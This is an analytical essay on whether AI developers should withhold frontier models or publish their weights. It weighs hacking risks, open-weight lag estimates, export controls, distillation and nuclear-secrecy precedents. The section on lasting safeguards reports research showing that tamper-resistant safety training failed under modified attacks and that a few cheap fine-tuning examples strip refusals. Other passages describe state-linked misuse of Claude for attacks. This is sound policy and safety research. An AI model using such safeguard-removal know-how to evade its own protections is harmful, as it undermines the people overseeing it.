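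*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused another team's request for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker. Z.ai makes the same case for smaller defenders. Baptista and Chen report that it plans to audit selected open-source projects and give them access to its models, much as Anthropic does through Glasswing.

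These cases don't show that defenders need the most dangerous open-weight models. GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models at hacking, yet it was good enough to read the logs. Withholding GLM-5.3 would not have taken that help away. A team that wants to find its own security flaws before an attacker does has a better case for needing the stronger model.

Anthropic can cite cases that support closed access. In 2026 it disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". CBS News reports that it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. In November 2025 it described a group, which it believed worked for the Chinese state, that had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. It could not have done any of this if the group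 had downloaded the model.

Being able to monitor users is an advantage, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it notices. The group had broken into a few of its targets before Anthropic stopped it. A banned user can also move to an open-weight model, so a ban achieves less as those models improve.

Hugging Face's difficulty and Anthropic's successes come partly from the same safeguards. If Anthropic relaxed them enough to let every investigator paste in attack code, more attackers would get through too. Kapoor and colleagues foresaw this in 2024, noting that searching for flaws isn't necessarily misuse and that a company may be unable to tell who is doing it for good reasons. Stricter filters on closed models therefore push honest defenders who haven't been vetted towards open ones.

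### Making safeguards last

If a developer could publish weights whose safeguards survived harmful retraining, much of this conflict would disappear. Researchers have tried two main approaches.

One defence is to train the model so that its safeguards are hard to remove. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attempts to retrain a model while they were still training it, and adjusted the weights so that those attempts would fail. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of retraining. Later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested the method again and found that small changes to the test were enough to make the protection fail. A defence that works only against the attacks its designers tried isn't much use for a downloadable model, because anyone with the file can keep trying new attacks for years.

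The second approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. On unrelated subjects, these models did about as well as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books. The researchers found filtering more than ten times as durable as earlier methods.

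The researchers showed that a model trained on filtered data can still use a dangerous fact if someone puts it in the prompt, so an attacker who already has the right documents could get help understanding them. Their experiment also can't rule out that a much larger model could work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, because the models they tested were tiny by 2026 standards.

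The companies that signed the July letter say openness makes safeguards easier to develop. Amodei writes that the opposite seems "at least as likely" to him. The research partly supports the companies, since outsiders with the weights could check whether a promised safeguard worked. But those outsiders often found that it didn't, and by then a real developer could not have taken the model back.

Filtering is also harder for hacking than for biology. Most people don't need a model that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous, and that knowledge is in a fairly small body of text. Hacking draws on ordinary programming, which is a large part of what customers want, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking without cybersecurity data in its training. Filtering is the most promising safeguard for open weights, but it works best in biology, even though tests have so far found little added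 danger there and the most in hacking, where filtering works worst.

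## Whom withholding delays

Four or five months after Anthropic decided to keep Mythos Preview off the market, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was about as good as Mythos at building attacks on a browser. A criminal who waited for the download lost a few months. A spy agency that could steal Mythos or train its own model may have lost less. A small hospital that never got access to Mythos lost at least as much time as the criminal, and more if it had nobody who could run GLM-5.3. Withholding a model does good only if the benefit of delaying harmful users outweighs the harm of delaying everyone else.

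### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure the open-weight lag by taking an open-weight model's test score and looking up when a closed model first scored as high. If a closed model reached that score in March and the open-weight model reached it in July, the lag is four months.

Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index, estimates that the lag has been about four months since January 2026. On hacking tasks, AISI found a lag of six to ten months in its tests between January and September 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, as Commey (2026) reports in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The newest figure, from Raschka's December comparison, is about three months.

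CAISI's testers reported longer lags. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, they placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May. In July they judged GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, a model "released about six months earlier". But Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in June, so the gap between the releases was closer to four months.

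These figures are rough, but most fall between three and seven months. They don't show how long any particular person waits. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a small company may wait much longer. Price also matters. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt to break into a simulated network would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, which may partly make up for the DeepSeek model being weaker.

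### A model of who waits

Commey turns the argument about delay into a mathematical model with three groups. Skilled attackers, such as states and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through middlemen or use a foreign model. Casual attackers use whatever is easy to download. Defenders are the many people who maintain software, from volunteers to hospital staff.

If the developer keeps its weights private, skilled attackers and defenders each look for a substitute that is good enough. The model gives each group a constant chance of finding one in any month. If a group waits *w* months on average, its chance of still having no substitute after *t* months is

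e^(−t/w).

Publishing the weights gives everyone the model at once. Compared with withholding, a group's gain from publication is the model's usefulness to that group multiplied by the chance that the group would not otherwise have found a substitute. A group that would probably have found one anyway gains little.

The main result is that withholding puts skilled attackers ahead of defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. This doesn't mean the developer should publish, because publication also helps casual attackers and nobody can reverse it. At a given date, publishing does more good than harm if the benefit to defenders exceeds the damage from both kinds of attacker plus any permanent loss.

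This example uses invented numbers and looks one year ahead. If all small defenders had the model, they would prevent 100 points of damage. Skilled attackers with the model would cause 100 points, and casual attackers would cause 20. Permanent loss counts for another 10.

| | Points at stake | Average wait | Chance of still waiting after a year | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small defenders | 100 | 24 months | 61% | +61 |
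| Skilled attackers | 100 | 12 months | 37% | −37 |
| Casual attackers | 20 | No substitute | 100% | −20 |
| Permanent loss | 10 | | | −10 |
| Total | | | | −6 |

The developer should withhold the model, though only just. If skilled attackers waited six months on average instead of 12, their chance of still waiting after a year would fall to 14%, the total would rise to +17, and the developer should publish. Publishing and withholding come out equal when their average wait is about ten months.

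If the skilled attacker is a Chinese agency that already has an equally good model, withholding doesn't delay it, and the total is +31. This is a bigger problem for Khosla, who worried mainly about China, than for Hinton, who worries about people without a state behind them. If casual attackers could do 60 points of damage instead of 20, withholding would be right even if China already had the model.

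Faster vetting could also change the answer. If small defenders could get approved access within six months on average, they would gain only 14 points from publication. If skilled attackers also waited six months, the total would be −30. So a developer that wants to justify withholding has good reason to approve defenders quickly.

A shorter open-weight lag has a different effect from faster attackers. It makes the decision matter less without changing the answer, because a new open-weight model reaches everybody. Suppose that, besides the other routes, a rival's equally capable open-weight model would arrive after six months on average. The chance that it had not arrived within a year would be 14%, so every gain and loss in the example would shrink to 14%, including the permanent loss, since nobody could recall the rival's weights either. The −6 would become −0.8 and the +17 would become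 +2.3.

The model makes several assumptions that are probably false. It treats each group's search as independent, although one open-weight release can end them all on the same day. It also treats a substitute as either good enough or useless, and assumes the developer keeps its promises about access. Most importantly, nobody has measured the waits or the damage.

Commey tested the effect of this uncertainty by trying 2,048 combinations of inputs in a fuller version of the model. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders early access and publishing later in 31.3%, keeping the AI closed in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities. When he allowed a wider range of inputs, keeping the AI closed was best in 32.3% of cases, almost as often as publishing with safeguards. So the model is useful for finding out what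 people disagree about, but a developer can't use it to decide what to do.

### A head start for defenders

A head start gives selected defenders access to a model before everyone else, as it did for members of Glasswing. It protects people only if system owners install security fixes before attackers have an equally good model.

Suppose a closed model finds serious flaws in 1,000 programs, and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months later. The repair speeds are invented. If owners repair half of the remaining programs every month, as they might when updates install themselves, they will have repaired about 940 by then. If they take a year to repair half, as they might with hospital equipment, they will have repaired only about 210, and attackers can use the open-weight model to look for flaws in the other 790.

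With a lag of eight months, the fast owners would repair 996 programs and the slow ones about 370. But the slow owners would reach 370 in four months if they worked twice as fast. Paying for repairs is probably easier than persuading every other developer to wait.

Some attackers will get a substitute before the open-weight model appears. Commey gives the chance that a repair comes before both events as

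μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the monthly rate of repair, λ is the monthly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in months. In the example, μ is 0.69 for the fast owners and 0.058 for the slow ones. If attackers need 12 months on average, λ is 0.083. The fast owners then repair about 85% of the programs in time and the slow ones about 18%.

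In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. That could speed up repairs, but the announcement gave no figures for how long they take. Without such figures, a developer can't show that its head start protected anyone.

### Where export controls work

A government that wants a longer lag has to slow down other countries' developers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have published a model's weights and lost control of them, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the clearest example of a chokepoint. Refusing to sell them to a Chinese company can slow the training of its next model, but it can't stop the company from publishing one it has already trained.

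The United States has loosened some of its limits on China's access to chips and tightened others. In January 2026 the government began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, having previously refused most of them. In November it tightened the rules on renting, because Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. A data centre now needs a licence to give a Chinese company access to more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips provide, and existing providers have 90 days to get one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also covers using such access to train models for Chinese companies. The rule is too new to have had a visible effect on the lag.

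The United States has also tried to control models directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. The rule exempted published weights, which Gomes calls a paradox, since it left most open models outside the controls. The exemption was realistic, because a licence can't keep a file in the country once anyone can download it, but it also let companies escape the rule by publishing their weights. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and repealed it in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

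The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further by treating the use of a model as an export. If someone in Paris sends a prompt to a computer in Virginia and gets a reply, the weights never leave Virginia. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether the company has exported anything. The order worked in practice because Anthropic could switch its models off. No government could have switched off GLM-5.3, so export law currently has the most power over the models that are already easiest to control.

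### Chinese models in America

American officials have considered stronger measures against Chinese developers. One is to add them to the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed firms with controlled goods and technology without a licence. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

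After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. They backed off after technology companies objected. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. This seems inconsistent with Amodei's public opposition to a ban and OpenAI's signature on the industry letter. Anthropic declined to comment, and the newspaper relied partly on unnamed officials. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the government had still not listed the companies by mid-October.

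Blacklisting DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but a criminal who had already downloaded its weights would keep them. Barring American businesses from using the models would do nothing about misuse, as Amodei pointed out, and it could raise those businesses' costs considerably. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies which found that open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. A startup that spends $20,000 a month on an open-weight model might have to pay between $67,000 and $200,000 a month for a closed one.

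An article in Just Security argues that restricting American open-weight models probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The second effect is plausible. A university in Kenya that can't afford a closed model, for example, would download the best open model still available.

On 4 August the White House told AI companies that its new testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The programme is voluntary, so it could not have forced Moonshot to take part. CAISI can test any model it can download, as it did with GLM-5.3, but by then everyone else can download it too. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk. An exemption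 gives a cautious developer that keeps its weights private more work than a careless one that publishes them.

### Distillation

A developer can keep its model's weights secret and still help rivals who distil the model by training their own on its answers. This is easier than working out good answers from scratch, especially if rivals can also see the model's reasoning.

In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to make Kimi K3. Moonshot denied it, and several AI researchers doubted the claim was technically plausible, GZERO Media reports. Because of the June order, Fable had been available for less than three weeks when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. That gives the researchers' doubts some support, since three weeks is very little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in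 a final round of training, or learned from older Claude models, but nobody has published evidence that settles the matter.

In October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude and introduced new defences. One stops customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that help them extract the model's reasoning. Zhou describes this as part of a wider American response that relies on technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American open models.

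Distillation is probably not the only reason the lag is short. Few people outside Glasswing could use Mythos Preview, so rivals had little chance to copy its answers. Yet within months, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it at building browser attacks. Z.ai had let its model practise finding flaws, a task in which a crash or a leaked password shows whether an attack worked. Z.ai may also have learned from other American models, but even if distillation stopped completely, the lag might still be only months.

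### Whether China will keep publishing

Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, the Chinese government has more influence over the lag than the American government does. Chinese companies have had good reasons to publish their models, because American controls limit their supply of chips and outside developers improve published models for free. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", as The Wire China (2026) reported.

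Three months later, on 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would require a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- The developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
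- It has at least two trillion weights. Only four Chinese models did at the time, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some recognised measure, such as performance, safety or amount of use.

GLM-5.3 has only 320 billion weights, so a rule based on size alone would miss one of the best Chinese models at hacking. The ranking condition might cover a model like it. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would also ban the export of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code or escaping from a sandbox. Depending on how officials set the limits, Z.ai might be unable to publish a stronger successor.

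The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent criminals and other non-state groups from using AI against critical infrastructure, which is close to Hinton's argument. But it also says it wants to support open source. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, models that are already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get automatic licences once the company had registered. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through online services, a kind of access that the American government restricted in June.

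Observers disagree about how much would change. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for openness. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply, but is not doing so now. Colville asks whether automatic licences will be mere paperwork or a new means of control. If developers have to tell a ministry about every release, the ministry can at least delay the ones it dislikes.

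Chinese companies have so far kept publishing model weights. Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the ministries began requiring registration for exports of the listed technologies. This is only weak evidence about next year because, as ChinaTalk points out, companies have a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive. The models Alibaba plans, with five to ten trillion weights, would all need licences.

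If China did stop releasing models for download, criminals who rely on them would wait longer for each new ability, and withholding American models would do more good than it does now. Hospitals and poorer countries would also wait longer, unless developers of closed models approved them for access faster. The Chinese army would still have whatever Chinese laboratories could build.

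## Nuclear physics: what secrecy did and what control of materials did

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, also wanted delay. In January 1939, while living in New York, he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium atoms by hitting them with neutrons, small particles found in the core of an atom. If each split atom released two or more neutrons, these could split other atoms, starting a chain reaction that might drive a power station or a bomb. Szilard asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing about chain reactions before Hitler's government took an interest.

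### One laboratory could end the agreement

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French team. Their surviving letters and telegrams show that Szilard was tentative. He said that some physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such results out of the journals, that he would cable if they decided anything, and that the letter was "merely a precaution". Enrico Fermi, working on the same problem at Columbia University, had responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!". The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days after Szilard and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

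German troops marched into Prague on 15 March. A few days later Szilard and his friend Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold back Columbia's results. Fermi thought publication was basic to science, but he gave way because the other two outvoted him. On 31 March the group proposed to physicists in Paris that papers still go to journals, which would record the date they received them but not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed.

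The French cabled back that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported related work. That work concerned only a harmless side effect, but the French had other reasons for refusing. They doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, they needed published results to raise money for research on nuclear power, and they expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. Later in April Joliot-Curie wrote that he accepted the principle, but that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory capable of doing the research. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, and the people who broke the agreement weren't reckless.

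On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. Weart reports that this convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. One of them warned the British government, and three others wrote to ministries in Berlin. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's effort to keep such results secret disastrous. But German physicists could have done the experiment themselves, so the paper probably only brought their programme forward.

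### The number Fermi kept back

A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is a cheap option. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, and the figure was encouragingly low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side, and Fermi kept the figure secret.

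That summer American physicists finally agreed to a general system in which journal editors sent papers they were unsure about publishing to a committee under Gregory Breit, who circulated them and decided with his colleagues which to hold back. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth stresses in his official 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, that the arrangement was purely voluntary. At the start it missed a paper from Berkeley that described the first step towards making plutonium. The journal Physical Review printed the paper in June because its authors hadn't seen the connection with bombs.

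In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme turned to heavy water instead and never got enough of it. In *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), Richard Rhodes presents Fermi's silence about his own graphite measurement as coming just in time to keep the Germans from using a cheap moderator. Weart likewise thinks that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If they are right, this is the best example of secrecy working as its supporters hope.

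Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reach a different conclusion from the German reports. They recalculated the results and found that the graphite Bothe tested absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the graphite in Fermi's first reactor, mainly because it contained boron. The Americans had found an unusually pure coke (the raw material for graphite) at an oil company in Pennsylvania, and the US government had commandeered the factories of the largest graphite maker. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. The German army knew about the impurity when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice.

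On this account, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's number that pure carbon worked, but they still wouldn't have had any. Weart's view still has some support, since the Germans would have started looking for impurities a year earlier if they had known the number, and a manager at Siemens claimed after the war that his company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. But the Americans wanted 250 tons for their reactor, so the shortage of material probably mattered more than the missing number.

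### What silence and spies told Stalin

Soviet physicists had learned about chain reactions from the papers that Szilard failed to stop. In February 1941 the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* urged military work on uranium and noted that most of the relevant research had appeared abroad.

In April 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission, and he correctly inferred that scientists there were working on it in secret. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) quotes a veteran of the Soviet programme who said the letter may have played some role in Stalin's decision that November to start a project. Stalin also had reports from spies in Britain, which were probably more persuasive. He could infer from the lack of published research that others were trying to build a bomb,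 but he could not learn from it how to build one.

Spies supplied much of the rest. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of it. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without espionage the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, and he thought the uranium supply had a large effect on the timetable. Pais relays a story that supports Holloway on the importance of materials, which Fuchs couldn't supply. When the head of the Soviet project showed Stalin a ball of plutonium in 1949, Stalin asked how many more there were. There were none, because the ball contained all the plutonium the country had made.

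### The Smyth Report and "restricted data"

Khosla asked in 2024 whether anyone would open-source the Manhattan Project. The American government did publish an account of it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The Nuclear Museum explains that this account, Smyth's report, described the project's laboratories, factories and basic physics. The Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn saw a copy on his way to the Gulag, according to Secrecy News (2021).

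The report revealed much less than Khosla's question implies, since it covered physics in far more detail than chemistry and engineering, where many of the hardest problems lay. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in his preface that the report contained everything the government could release without harming national security. Von Hippel's *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* therefore treats it partly as a line between what scientists could and could not discuss. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, makes the related point that releasing some information can strengthen the secrecy of the rest.

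The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 wrote that secrecy into law. It defined as "restricted data" all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the government had released it. People call restricted data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. With ordinary secrets, an official has to decide to classify a document. D’Agostino (2021), introducing an interview with Wellerstein, explains that people thought the bomb was so unlike other threats that it needed its own legal category. A second Act in 1954 kept the rule but let private companies work on nuclear power.

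Scientists disagreed about how much there was to keep secret. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said that the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no real secret, but that the hydrogen bomb did.

In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily forbade publication. Before a higher court could rule, other people published similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article that November. So no appeal court has decided whether the government may suppress an idea that a private citizen worked out without access to secrets.

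### What control of materials did

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Roughly four-fifths of that went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4% to Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether newly qualified physicists without access to secrets could design a bomb. They produced a credible design from published literature, but a real country would also have had to make the material and build the bomb.

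When President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in December 1953, he accepted that nuclear knowledge would spread. The United States released much of what it knew about reactors, trained foreign scientists and supplied equipment, and in return it wanted assurance that the recipients wouldn't build weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to compare a country's records with the uranium and plutonium they find there, and monitors the material with seals and cameras between visits. Most countries later accepted such inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

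The non-proliferation system has failed several times. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 war. Still, the Belfer Center article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* credits the system with holding the number of countries with nuclear weapons to nine. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s.

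Nobody can say exactly how much of this is due to inspection. Many countries never wanted the bomb, and others relied on American protection or gave up their programmes under American pressure, as Taiwan and South Korea did. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapons design also depends on practical skill learned from colleagues. If they are right, the Nth Country result is less alarming than it sounds.

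Secrecy also seems to have helped where it protected the means of making the material. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. So secrecy and control of materials overlap. But secrecy about how a bomb works didn't last, and a country that knows how to build one still needs the uranium or plutonium.

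### Five questions about the nuclear case

| | 1939 to 1945 | After 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| What did people withhold? | A few measurements and predictions, then nearly everything about the project | Weapon designs and ways of making the material |
| Who decided who got it? | Physicists and journal editors, then the army | The government, under the Atomic Energy Acts |
| Did others get there anyway? | Not during the war | Yes, the Soviet Union by 1949 and seven other states that have weapons today |
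| What other control existed? | Shortages of uranium, heavy water and pure graphite | Inspections, export controls, alliances and treaties |
| What did withholding cost? | Scientific credit and open criticism | Strained alliances, slower civilian research and hidden abuses |

Wartime secrecy did scientists fairly little harm. Szilard suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the papers they couldn't publish. Two letters that the discoverers of plutonium sent to the Physical Review appeared only after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*. In 1946 the army itself asked for the release of whatever wartime research it could safely make public, according to APS News (2024).

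Permanent secrecy did more harm. The 1946 Act cut off Britain, which had contributed scientists and research to the bomb, so the British built their own and tested it in 1952. Officials also used secrecy to avoid embarrassment. A 1947 memo from the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that had taken over the programme, told staff not to release documents about experiments on humans that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. An AI company that alone decides what outsiders may see would also be tempted to hide embarrassing information.

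### Chips in place of uranium

Developers of frontier models in some ways resemble nuclear physicists in 1939. Several groups are close to the same results, any of them can publish, and the research has valuable peaceful uses. Rivals can also learn from an announcement that something is possible, even if the developer withholds the details. But model weights are more like a finished weapon than a bomb design, because a thief needs only computers to use them. Someone who stole a bomb design in 1945 still needed a plutonium factory.

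People who want to control AI through materials therefore focus on chips. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat chips as a possible "fissile material of the future" and algorithmic advances as the nuclear science. Gomes proposes an international body that would do for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear energy. The comparison works fairly well before a model is trained, because few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the data centres that hold them in large numbers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

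Once a developer has trained a model, the comparison gets much weaker. Each nuclear bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, but a developer needs the chips for training only once, however many copies of the model people make. After someone publishes the weights, inspectors can't stop other people from getting them.

Retraining can also be too small to notice. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples and less than $0.20 of computing weakened a model's safeguards, whereas turning a power station's fuel into a bomb would cost far more. European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but removing refusals from a downloaded model takes far fewer.

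The amount of computing that a dangerous model needs will probably fall as well. If it halved every year, a rate invented for this example, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train this year would take 1,000 in five years, and inspectors would have to watch many more buildings. By one estimate that Gomes cites, the cost of using, rather than training, a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs hasn't fallen nearly as fast.

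Chips are also harder to inspect than uranium. Weapons-grade uranium is suspicious in itself if a country has promised not to build weapons. A rack of AI chips might be forecasting the weather or training a hacking model, so an inspector would need reliable records of what it had been doing. That is why Gomes and Bengio both want controls built into the chips, although people could still run a published model on older chips.

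### A "born secret" rule for AI research

Some supporters of restriction would also control knowledge, by letting the government classify AI research. Mark and Scher think this would be hard to defend under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. A ban on publishing research would be a classic prior restraint, in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

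The government might have had a reasonable chance of showing that for the hydrogen bomb, but it gave up before the appeal. It would be much harder to show for a paper on training models more cheaply. Such a paper might bring a dangerous model a few weeks closer, but only after somebody else had spent a lot of money on chips, and it would also help hospitals that wanted a cheaper model.

Model weights may have less legal protection than papers. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably covers algorithms because engineers discuss them with each other, whereas weights are instructions to a machine that nobody reads as an expression of ideas. On that view, a rule requiring a licence to release weights could survive in court where a ban on research papers would fail. Courts haven't settled the question, and Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law for either policy.

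*AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, suggests that the Atomic Energy Act might also apply to an AI model that revealed restricted data about weapons. In The Progressive's case, once the government had shown that the information could do harm, Judge Warren seems to have assumed that the publisher intended harm. A court that followed him could hold a developer responsible for an answer the developer never meant its model to give. But his ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the Act covers only nuclear information, not information about hacking or viruses.

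Mark and Scher use the nuclear past as a precedent for classifying AI research. They cite the older version of the graphite story, which Park and colleagues have since challenged, and the fact that no terrorist group is known to have a nuclear weapon. They acknowledge that the effect of the secrecy law may be indirect. A terrorist group can't build a plutonium bomb without plutonium, however much it has read. An American rule on AI research would also leave Chinese developers free to publish, and Joliot-Curie raised the same kind of objection in 1939.

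## Cryptography and hacking tools: when restriction gave way to publication

After the Second World War, the US State Department kept encryption on the Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, so nobody could export it without a licence. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Supporters of open AI cite this case because officials spent more than twenty years trying to stop strong encryption from spreading and then mostly gave up.

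### The warning letter of 1977

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that other people can overhear. Until then, people had to exchange a key in advance, perhaps by courier, which was practical for embassies but not for a shop with a million customers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material but still regarded their technique as classified, as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports from an internal NSA history.

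In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference on it. He warned that publishing such papers could break arms export law. Journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Its director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own, as Wallerstein records in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982).

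Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal. He told Hellman that the university would defend him in court but couldn't go to jail for him. He advised two students against presenting their own papers as they had planned, partly because a long trial would be harder on them than on a professor with tenure. In October the students stood on the stage while Hellman presented the papers for them, and the government took no action.

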